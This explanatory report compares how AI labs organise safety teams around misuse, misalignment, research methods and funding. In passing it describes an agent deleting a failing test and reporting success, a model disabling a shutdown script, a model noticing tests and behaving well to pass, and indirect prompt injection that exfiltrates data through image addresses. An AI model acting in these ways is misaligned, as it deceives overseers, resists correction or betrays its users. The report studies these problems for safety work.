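Some of their examples show how fine the distinctions are. A model that jokes about death to a user, without having been told the user is at a funeral, has made a mistake. A model that praises a weak argument because the user likes it is misaligned. Researchers could in principle find the part of that model that tracks the user's opinion and changes the answer to match. If people come to prefer AI companions to their friends, that is a structural risk, since nobody intends it and it builds up over years.

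Shah and colleagues left mistakes out because their plan covers only harm severe enough to significantly hurt humanity. They think a mistake is unlikely to cause such harm by itself. Engineers already have good ways of preventing industrial disasters, and defences that can withstand a deliberate attacker should withstand an accident too. They make exceptions for an AI scientist that might invent something terrible without realising what it is, and for armies that might rush AI into use because their rivals are doing the same. For such cases they suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous decisions, or having a separate system check each action before it takes effect.

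They left structural risks out because a developer can do little about them. People may first have to debate politically what would count as a solution. Technical work can still help a little. For instance, if developers learn to train models to follow almost any rule, governments will be able to realistically impose a wider range of rules.

A company that based its teams on the plan would also have no team responsible for many smaller harms. The plan doesn't count a fatal self-driving car crash as severe harm. It also wouldn't count one person's breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot, though someone at the company has to deal with it.

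Google DeepMind has people working outside the plan's two main areas. Dragan and colleagues mention research on harmful content and bias, as well as two internal councils. One, led by cofounder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for AGI, and the other reviews projects against the company's AI principles. A council can notice that no team is responsible for a problem, but it would then have to find one with time to take it on.

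### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic assigns work on misuse mainly to its Safeguards organization, whose staff include specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they write the rules for using Claude, advise the people who train it, test new models, run the filters and ban accounts. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests suggested that spammers could use it to make and spread more spam. Safeguards responded by developing new ways to detect this and adding an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

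A Threat Intelligence team works with Safeguards on real cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who follow up suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts involved and then use what they have learned to improve the defences. This is close to police work, and few alignment researchers would have the training for it.

The Alignment team is responsible for the model's own behaviour. Anthropic says the team develops training methods and data, tests whether models stay honest and harmless in many circumstances, and builds safety structures around them. The team also works on Claude's persona, the character Anthropic wants it to have. A team that decides how a model should behave will probably end up with some say over its personality, even though that isn't obviously safety work.

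Anthropic's Frontier Red Team doesn't fit on either side of the divide between misuse and misalignment. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, described it as part of both the policy and the research organizations, with small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. It sorts its work by what a model can do, which makes sense because a dangerous ability matters for both risks. A model that can run a large cyberattack might do so for a criminal or unprompted, and the test for the ability is much the same. OpenAI has separate leads for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, which reflects similar reasoning. The Frontier Red Team's work is also meant for people outside the company. Anthropic says the team produces evidence of emerging risks and prototype defences, and translates its findings for officials and industry.

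In February 2026 a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic groups the goals under four main headings:

- Security means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.
- Safeguards means preventing dangerous use of the models, by customers or within Anthropic itself.
- Alignment means ensuring that the models don't cause harm autonomously and that they behave as the company's published constitution for Claude describes.
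- Policy means working out and promoting a way for governments to manage AI risks across the industry.

In Anthropic's list of goals, the Safeguards and Alignment headings correspond closely to misuse and misalignment. The list also covers dangerous use inside the company, which partly addresses the problem of the developer's own staff. However, the headings don't match the teams exactly. Anthropic expects many of the goals to need people from different departments who report to different managers, and it published the list partly to push them to work together. This suggests that the boundaries between teams cause some trouble.

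### Tools that both sides need

One of the roadmap's goals doesn't fit under any of the four headings, so Anthropic calls it cross-cutting. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble from insiders, "both human and AI". Suppose the records show that someone altered a set of training data overnight. The company won't know whether a careless employee, a spy or a model did it until it has investigated, so a rule that sends human culprits to one team and AI culprits to another is of little use at that stage.

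Anthropic had already given one team work on both risks in 2025, when it founded its Safeguards Research Team to study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". The team works closely with the rest of Safeguards, so it can quickly see whether its methods work in the product. Anthropic also expected this arrangement to help reveal early signs of misalignment.

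Monitoring is a good task for a shared team because misuse and misalignment monitors check for different things but use much of the same infrastructure. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug that is making a test fail, and the agent deletes the test and reports that everything works. A misuse monitor checks for harmful requests, so it would raise no alarm. A misalignment monitor would raise one because it compares what the programmer wanted with what the agent did. Both need a record of the session, an AI model cheap enough to run on huge numbers of records, and people to review the alarms.

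This machinery is expensive. Anthropic's filters have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or interrupting harmless conversations. If the two teams don't talk to each other, they might each build a system like this, or the misuse team might build one that only examines requests while the alignment team waits for a monitor that nobody is making. Companies have little reason to publicise either failure, so it is hard to say how often these failures happen.

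Red teaming is also used for both misuse and misalignment, and much of the skill needed for the first carries over to the second. When Shah and colleagues test defences against misuse, the red team plays a malicious customer. For misalignment, they propose a "control evaluation", in which the red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt something harmful and then checks whether the defences stop it.

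### Agents that take orders from a web page

Some problems belong to both misuse and misalignment. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The agent can't reliably distinguish the text it should summarise from its user's orders, so it may obey. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it also works with instructions hidden in a web page.

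Willison (2025), in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, describes a less visible way for the agent to leak the data. The agent writes the private information into the web address of an image. When the user's device tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker's computer. The user may see only a missing picture.

This is misuse in the sense that a person with bad intentions got the model to do harm. But the attacker isn't the user, so the usual defences don't fit. Banning the account would punish the victim, and vetting customers wouldn't help because the customer is honest. It also looks like misalignment, since the model acted against the wishes of its developer and its user, but the model has no hidden aim of its own. It was built to follow instructions and followed the wrong ones.

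Better training can make agents harder to fool, but probably can't solve the problem by itself. A Google paper on the security of AI agents, which Willison quotes, says that current language models don't rigorously separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Agents that work in many steps are at greater risk, because each step is another chance for planted text to divert them. So the developer also has to use ordinary computer security to limit what an agent can reach and what it can send. For example, an agent that can read bank statements but can't send anything out is much less useful to a thief.

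The companies have found owners for this problem, even though it involves both misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind gave it to security specialists, and its Security & Privacy Research Team published *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). At Anthropic, Safeguards added protections against it before the release of the computer-use tool. The problem is easy to notice and embarrasses the company, and a customer who has lost data will complain. But the owner still depends on other teams, because security specialists may be able to restrict an agent's access but not retrain the model.

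The overlap extends beyond planted instructions. After Claude models got into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic blamed an operational security failure and two alignment issues, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### Users in distress

Other problems fit neither category. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts isn't an adversary, and a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions usually isn't pursuing any plan. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, OpenAI's data in 2025 suggested that about three million ChatGPT users showed signs of a serious mental health emergency, such as psychosis, mania or emotional reliance on AI, and that more than a million talked to it about suicide every week. The parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over their son's death, and the company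 admitted that its protections had weakened during longer conversations.

The standard defences against misuse could make things worse here, because refusing to talk to people in despair, or banning them, might leave them alone when they most need help. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an organization that runs online crisis support, partly so that Claude learns to discuss these subjects instead of simply refusing.

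Misalignment covers only some of the problems that one person could run into with AI in the same month. Shah and colleagues count flattery by a model as misalignment, but they list AI companions that draw people away from real relationships under structural risks. If a model fails to realise that a user is in danger because the user has never mentioned it, that falls under mistakes.

At OpenAI, much of this research fell to Andrea Vallone, who had founded the Model Policy team. She spent a year leading work on how models should respond to emotional dependence and signs of mental illness, then left at the end of 2025. Others also worked on parts of the problem. A Model Behavior team was responsible for the chatbot's tone, and OpenAI hired a psychiatrist. Fortune (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who joined in August 2025 as a second chief executive, made mental health one of her first initiatives.

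At Anthropic, by contrast, the Safeguards team leads work on users in distress, the company says. The ASU+GSV Summit biography *Ryn Linthicum* says the company's head of user well-being policy works on child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content to prevent "harmful misuse". "Misuse" is an odd word for someone in a crisis talking to a chatbot. Vallone joined Anthropic's Alignment team under Jan Leike, a former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. If Vallone has continued the same research there, both Safeguards and Alignment now work on the problem.

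The lack of a category for flattery doesn't fully explain why people came to harm, because staff at OpenAI had noticed the problem but couldn't hold up the release. According to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times investigation, the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery before OpenAI released the model, but the company decided that performance metrics mattered more. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

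Still, the categories contributed to that. OpenAI didn't score flattery as a danger under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, so staff who were worried about it had no procedure to invoke, as they would have had for bioweapons, and had to persuade people who wanted more users.

Some harms fall outside both categories by definition. Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so harm that follows from what the developer wanted is neither. Gizmodo reports that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that a safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow a more personable chatbot and erotica for verified adults. Whether it should is an ethical question, and building a better filter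 or a more obedient model would not settle it. OpenAI had a head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, but Tom's Guide reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, that she had left.

### What a clear adversary is good for

Defenders of the division can reply that a team with a clear adversary also has a clear test of success. If the misuse team says its filters stop people from getting help with biological weapons, outsiders can try to get past them. Anthropic pays people who find universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get a model to answer many forbidden questions, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. It has also let American and British government testers attack its safeguards, and says this has led to improvements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in October 2026 the company completed a roadmap goal of building an internal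 red-teaming method to outperform the hundreds of people in its bounty programme.

This argument is strong because, by mixing misuse with vaguer problems, the company could lose one of the few parts of AI safety where it can tell whether it is improving. The test is limited because real attackers may try much harder than a red team. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, but they admit nobody yet knows how to turn the difficulty of a jailbreak into an estimate of overall risk.

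Only part of the misalignment problem has a clear test. A control evaluation can show whether the defences would stop a model that was trying to do harm, but not whether the model has harmful aims. Shah and colleagues consider two arguments a developer could make that it doesn't. The first is that training rewarded the right aims, but the developer would have trouble showing that the training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. The second is that researchers understand the model's internal workings well enough to certify it, which Shah and colleagues say is currently far off. For now, a developer can also argue that the model is too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried, but in April 2025 Shah and colleagues already expected that argument to stop working soon.

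Anthropic acknowledges that when users are in distress, their intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. In another test, researchers gave Claude models old conversations in which an earlier model might have been flattering the user, and checked whether the new model would correct course. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised disagreement, which could feel excessive to users. A team judged on that score alone could improve it by making Claude argue more with everyone, including people who were right.

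## How do teams built around a research method work, and what do they miss?

A company can also group its safety researchers by the technique they use. Anthropic has an Interpretability team, and Google DeepMind has one group for interpretability and another for amplified oversight. Researchers in these groups become very good at a difficult technique, and colleagues concerned with different risks can use their findings. But a group can keep improving its technique without learning whether it helps anyone. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers concluded in 2025 that they had done roughly that for much of the previous year.

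### How interpretability works

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Nobody chose what these numbers mean, so researchers have to work it out.

One of the simplest tools for this is a linear probe. Suppose a company wants to know when a user is trying to do harm. Researchers run a few thousand harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The probe takes very little extra compute because it uses activations the model already produces when it processes the prompt.

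Researchers can also change the activations, which they call steering. Anthropic did this in 2025 after Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become better at noticing tests and picked the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model took the tests again. This time it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Subtracting the pattern could have made the model look worse than it is if the pattern contained something related to misbehaviour itself, but Nanda and colleagues thought this unlikely.

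Lindsey's team had only five people. Nanda and colleagues, who do similar work at Google DeepMind, attribute its success partly to good judgement about which leads to follow and partly to being among the first to look inside each new model. Someone who joins for a single launch won't have much of that judgement. The tools also take time to build. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have made AI agents that compare a model before and after a change in its training, and colleagues working on alignment already use them to see what their own methods did. If the company broke up the team after each project, someone would have to keep rebuilding such tools.

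### How amplified oversight works

Google DeepMind's amplified oversight group works on the same problem the Superalignment team did, which is how to supervise a model that knows more than people do. According to Shah and Farquhar, most of its effort goes into experiments on debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge and training rewards the winner. The group hopes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent only has to find one flaw.

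A dishonest debater can get around this by hiding the flaw in its argument. Suppose it claims that a short contract is safe to sign, and supports this with 200 technical sub-claims that would each take days to check. Its opponent may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. The group's theorists have proposed a version called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of choosing one to attack. The dishonest debater then has to say which of those probabilities is unreasonable, and it can't do so because it made the sub-claims too obscure for anyone to assess.

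The group also studies the human judges. When people checked facts in AI-written answers, evidence supplied by an AI helped them a lot. But also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence level could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. This finding is useful to anyone who builds tools for human reviewers, whether they are looking for criminals or for a misaligned model.

Another of the group's methods, MONA, removes the incentive to cheat, so the overseer doesn't have to catch every trick. An agent normally learns to do whatever brings a reward at the end of a task, which may include setting up a trick early and exploiting it later. For example, a coding agent might write a weak test so that its bad code will pass. Under MONA, training rewards each step only for how promising it looks to an overseer at the time. The agent gets no credit when the bad code passes later,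 so it has no reason to write a weak test unless the overseer would rate that step highly.

### The case for keeping specialists together

Teams built around a research method can serve several kinds of safety work at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers work on probes against misuse and also investigate suspicious model behaviour to find out whether it has a malign cause. If they were on a misuse team, the company would probably still get the probes but lose most of the investigations.

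Their work may also remain useful after the danger that prompted it has passed. Today, people can learn a lot about a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Future models may do that reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, and Shah and Farquhar call preparing for this a key goal of their interpretability work. A method for reading those numbers would be useful whether the model was helping a fraudster or sabotaging its own developer. A team responsible only for biological weapons would struggle to justify the years it might take to develop that method.

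Specialists also belong to a field larger than any one company. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other organizations. A method team can hire from this field and compare its results with other people's, which mattered a good deal in 2025.

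Some of the benefits have nothing to do with safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field by a Stanford researcher, lists cases where studying a model's internals led to better AI. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of seeing what an image classifier responds to and built one of the best classifiers of the day. Such cases are decent evidence that interpretability discovers real things, but they also mean that a company can get plenty of value from an interpretability team without becoming much safer.

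### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal of interpretability to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would bring them closer to that goal. An SAE is a small neural network meant to break a model's activations down into all the concepts the model is using, whereas a linear probe can only find something researchers already know to look for.

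It does this by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few learned patterns:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

The SAE has a large dictionary of patterns, about 131,000 in some of Google DeepMind's versions, but it should use only a few at a time. Training therefore penalises it for errors in the sum and for using too many patterns. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and guess what it stands for.

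Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduced a design that gave a smaller error for the same number of patterns. This was progress by the team's measure, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the patterns with, so a smaller error doesn't show that the patterns are the right ones.

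Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, tested whether SAEs were useful in practice by using them to detect prompts from users who wanted to do harm, even when a jailbreak disguised the request. They trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen. Some of the test prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a nasty piece of text.

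The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses all the raw numbers, so it can easily pick up on a coincidence in the training data. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful patterns should be less prone to this.

The linear probe clearly outperformed the classifiers built on SAE patterns. The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE pattern couldn't even fit the training examples. One using about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

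Smith and colleagues also checked whether the SAE discarded information. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's rewritten activations instead of the originals, and it scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower with the retrained SAE. At the larger drop, the probe got about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe.

The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its best patterns for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. But SAEs may not be necessary even for finding such flaws, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

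One experiment alone wouldn't have changed the team's plans, but other studies had also found problems with SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAEs with simpler classifiers on a wide variety of datasets, and the SAEs rarely did better. Other researchers had disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. The team moved most of its effort to other topics and kept SAEs mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour.

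Looking back, Nanda and colleagues think the team made significant tactical mistakes. It had judged SAEs by the size of their errors and the number of patterns they used, and it learned little from six months of early work about whether SAEs would ever be useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that these measures may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

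A team of SAE experts will naturally look for ways to improve SAEs, but this team also designed a fair test of its favourite tool, published the bad result and changed its plans. That makes it hard to blame the way the company grouped its researchers. A misuse team might never have tried SAEs. That would have saved a year, but the team might also have taken longer to learn how well a linear probe, which takes little compute, can spot harmful intent.

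### Choosing the problem first

By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had concluded more broadly that researchers should start with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, then find a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and only then choose a method, trying the simplest first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

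For example, a team of experts on the insides of models investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown, and settled the question by reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt, without examining its internals. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looks a lot like self-preservation. The chain of thought suggested that the model was simply confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. This explanation may not hold for every model, because another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

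It's debatable whether a team that works this way is still a method team. Nanda and colleagues say they don't much care what anyone calls it. They still choose problems that suit their skills, such as explaining strange behaviour or working with activations. Choosing problems this way seems wiser than sticking to a single tool, but the team could still neglect a dangerous problem that suits nobody's skills.

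### Hunting for a hidden goal

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to a real investigation than most interpretability research. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. The organisers knew the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit, so they could tell whether the audit had worked.

At least two quite different methods helped uncover the model's hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues count the discovery among the successes of SAEs. This fits with the failure on harmful prompts, because a linear probe needs examples of what it's looking for, and the auditors had none. But the auditors also had training data, including a few obviously suspicious documents that had given the model its goal. Nanda and colleagues complain that some solutions amounted to a fancy search for those documents.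 They admire the experiment but doubt that such a search would work on a real misaligned model, which may not have picked up its goal from anything so easy to recognise.

The two methods could complement each other. Searching the training data might suggest a goal, and examining the model's internals might then show whether the model had adopted it. If the documents were missing or showed nothing suspicious, the auditors could start with the internals instead. Access matters as much as skill, because an auditor who could only chat with the model couldn't use either method.

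This is awkward for a company whose data specialists and interpretability researchers are on separate teams. Each team could do its part well and still miss the goal unless someone combined their results. The experiment's organisers gave everyone the same question, but a company needs to assign a person or team to ask it, and that job doesn't belong to any one research method.

### Success without an owner

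Suppose an interpretability team builds a lie detector that is right 95% of the time, both when a model lies and when it tells the truth. The team publishes the result and starts a new project. The company then considers running the detector on a million conversations a day. If nearly all of them are honest, the detector will raise about 50,000 false alarms daily, and the lies it misses may be the ones that matter most. The researchers did what they set out to do, but nobody is responsible for deciding how to handle the alarms or the missed lies.

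Better measures would help. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field. By that standard, the lie detector isn't finished until someone outside the field can use it to make a decision. Nanda and colleagues ask for something similar but warn that any such test can mislead. A detector that only picks up a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but fail on a model that was deceiving people strategically.

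A team that chooses its own measures also has a reason to choose problems it can solve. Shah and Farquhar observe that projects to test a model's alignment are usually important or tractable, but rarely both. Automated audits are tractable, though it's unclear whether they matter for the worst dangers. A test that still worked on a model that actively deceives its testers would be hugely important, but their team considers it very intractable. Researchers who want results will sensibly work on the audits. Someone responsible for the risk from deceptive models would also need a plan for the harder problem, even if it was only to restrict what those models could do.

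Google DeepMind's probes show that a method team can overcome this. Deploying them in the company's live systems was complicated because it affected so many parts of the infrastructure. Shah and Farquhar partly credit the deployment to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, which got people working on protections well before anyone needed them. The interpretability researchers knew how to build the probes, but the demand for them and the early start seem to have come largely from people thinking about a particular risk.

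### Google DeepMind's changing units

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had two main branches, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. An outside directory of AI safety research lists more units in its *Google Deepmind* entry, which covers work up to December 2025. The table compares those units with the research areas that Shah and Farquhar described in July 2026. Some of those areas may not be separate teams.

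| Work | Early 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Within AGI Alignment | Its own team | A research area focused on practical problems |
| Amplified oversight | Within AGI Alignment | Its own team | A research area, mostly debate |
| Severe risks | Frontier Safety | Risk Assessment; Mitigations | Spread across many Google teams |
| Models that may be misaligned | Research in both branches | Loss of Control | Agent control and monitoring; alignment evaluations |
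| Aligning current Gemini models | Mostly left to other teams | No separate unit listed | Deep Alignment |

The later units seem much more clearly responsible for particular risks. According to the directory, Mitigations handles things like account bans and resistance to jailbreaks, while Loss of Control covers alignment tests and ways to contain a model that can't be trusted. Google DeepMind advertised for an engineer on the Loss of Control team who would mainly help Google prepare to use potentially misaligned AI inside the company. This makes one team responsible for a specific danger and for building several layers of defence against it.

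This looks like a real but partial shift towards risk-based units. Frontier Safety already existed, so some of the new names probably come from dividing a branch that had grown. Google DeepMind also kept its method teams and seems to have added owners of risks alongside them. That is probably the better arrangement, since the Loss of Control team will need people who can interpret a model's internals.

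The newest area, Deep Alignment, is a bigger departure from how the AGI safety team used to work. The team once avoided working on the priorities of the current Gemini models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think those models probably resemble the AI systems that will speed up AI research closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Deep Alignment researchers look for projects that should still be useful on future models, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Their success depends on how Gemini behaves, whatever technique they use.

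Farquhar and Shah expect the team to spend more of its effort putting research into practice. They admit that its focus on future systems has probably made it late to some opportunities with current systems. They also want all the team's projects to contribute to one overall approach, which is a major reason it writes long technical plans.

Google planned to transfer a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organization in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Its work sounds close to that of the Risk Assessment unit, and it isn't clear how the two divide it. Having more risk teams doesn't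 guarantee that one team is responsible for each risk.

### Giving up on a method too soon

The main objection to starting with the problem is that good methods may need years before they beat simple ones. Leo Gao (2025), an OpenAI interpretability researcher, makes this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that if a company doesn't know why a safety technique works, it won't know when the technique is about to stop working. AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a deep understanding should eventually be worth more than a collection of tricks suited to them.

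Gao says the explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did it by training new models that are easier to understand, and Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder and that the approach itself can't scale to frontier models. A team with a two-week limit might have abandoned this research.

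Progress like this is difficult to judge. Gao says that interpretability has good measures, but that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones, so researchers must use weaker ones. Google DeepMind's team also had a measure that kept improving while the team worked on SAEs. Gao's measures are more demanding because they test whether an explanation accounts for what the model does, but a good score on a tiny model still wouldn't show whether a company's next release was safe.

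The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* predicts that a team that adopts Nanda and colleagues' approach will gradually drop its research into how models work. Looking inside a model takes more work than simpler methods, and if both have to compete on the same safety score, the team will keep whichever wins. This is a little unfair, since Nanda and colleagues would accept tests of understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. But teams do face pressure to show quick results.

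Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They think the most important discoveries might well come from undirected curiosity, and members of the team disagree about how much of it to allow. They reply that researchers enjoy such work and will do too much of it if left alone. Smith and colleagues also did not rule out SAEs permanently. They found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that would soon be fixed, and a newer SAE design had already made substantial progress on some known problems.

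A company such as Google DeepMind can cut back on a method without the whole field losing it, as long as AI companies publish what they learn. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models so that outsiders can continue the research, and its AGI safety team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Some OpenAI researchers are trying to understand small models completely. Anthropic traces circuits in much larger ones, an approach Gao describes as giving up some rigour for scale. Relying on others works less well for methods that need the largest models, because few people outside these companies can examine the internals of Gemini or Claude.

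## Which kind of team is easiest to fund and hardest to cut?

A safety team competes with the rest of its company for computing power and staff, and sometimes has to persuade the company to hold back a product that is otherwise ready to sell. Misuse teams seem best placed to do this, because a company may be unable to sell a powerful model without their work. Method teams also do fairly well, partly because good researchers want to join them. Teams that work on distant dangers are in the weakest position, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was despite being promised a fifth of the company's computing power. However, all the clear closures happened at OpenAI, so its leaders may be more to blame than the way it divided its teams.

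### A fifth of what?

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 with a promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later, and the company was growing very quickly.

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives figures that show roughly how much this matters. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's computing power at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 GW. If that amount stays fixed while the total grows, then:

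share of a later year's total = 20% × (2023 total ÷ later total)

| Year | OpenAI's total | 0.04 GW as a share | 0.01 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The last column is based on a less generous reading of the promise, in which the team gets 5% a year for four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team as saying that OpenAI never explained which reading it meant. It could even have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

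These numbers are rough, since "secured" might have included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But under any definition, the promised compute would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total, because it was a fifth of a fixed amount. A fifth of each year's total would have come to 0.38 GW in 2025, nearly twice all the compute OpenAI had in 2023.

Kahn reported that the team didn't get anything close to a fifth of the 2023 amount either. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in the New Yorker that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its real share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers thought OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

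A share of 1% or 2% might barely satisfy the stingier reading. In 2024 it would have been 0.006 to 0.012 GW, and a team due 5% of the 2023 total should get 0.01 GW. Hardly anyone who read the announcement would have expected so little, but it's difficult to hold a company to a promise this vague. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, rather than arguing that OpenAI had kept it.

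OpenAI's process for allocating computing power made things harder. Kahn reports that the company reviewed allocations every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between reviews, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. So the team had to defend a four-year programme every three months against people who could point to a launch date.

Those people could also point to revenue. Friar says OpenAI's annual revenue grew in line with its computing power, from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 0.04 GW corresponds to about $400 million a year. This is an average, so the chips Superalignment wanted might have earned much less, but Friar is convinced that more computing power would have brought in customers and money faster.

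Superalignment published the weak-to-strong experiment after five months. It was good research, but nobody at OpenAI needed the result to ship a product. The clearest short-term benefit to the company may have been keeping staff, which a promise can do for a while even if the company doesn't keep it. Leike told the New Yorker that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool".

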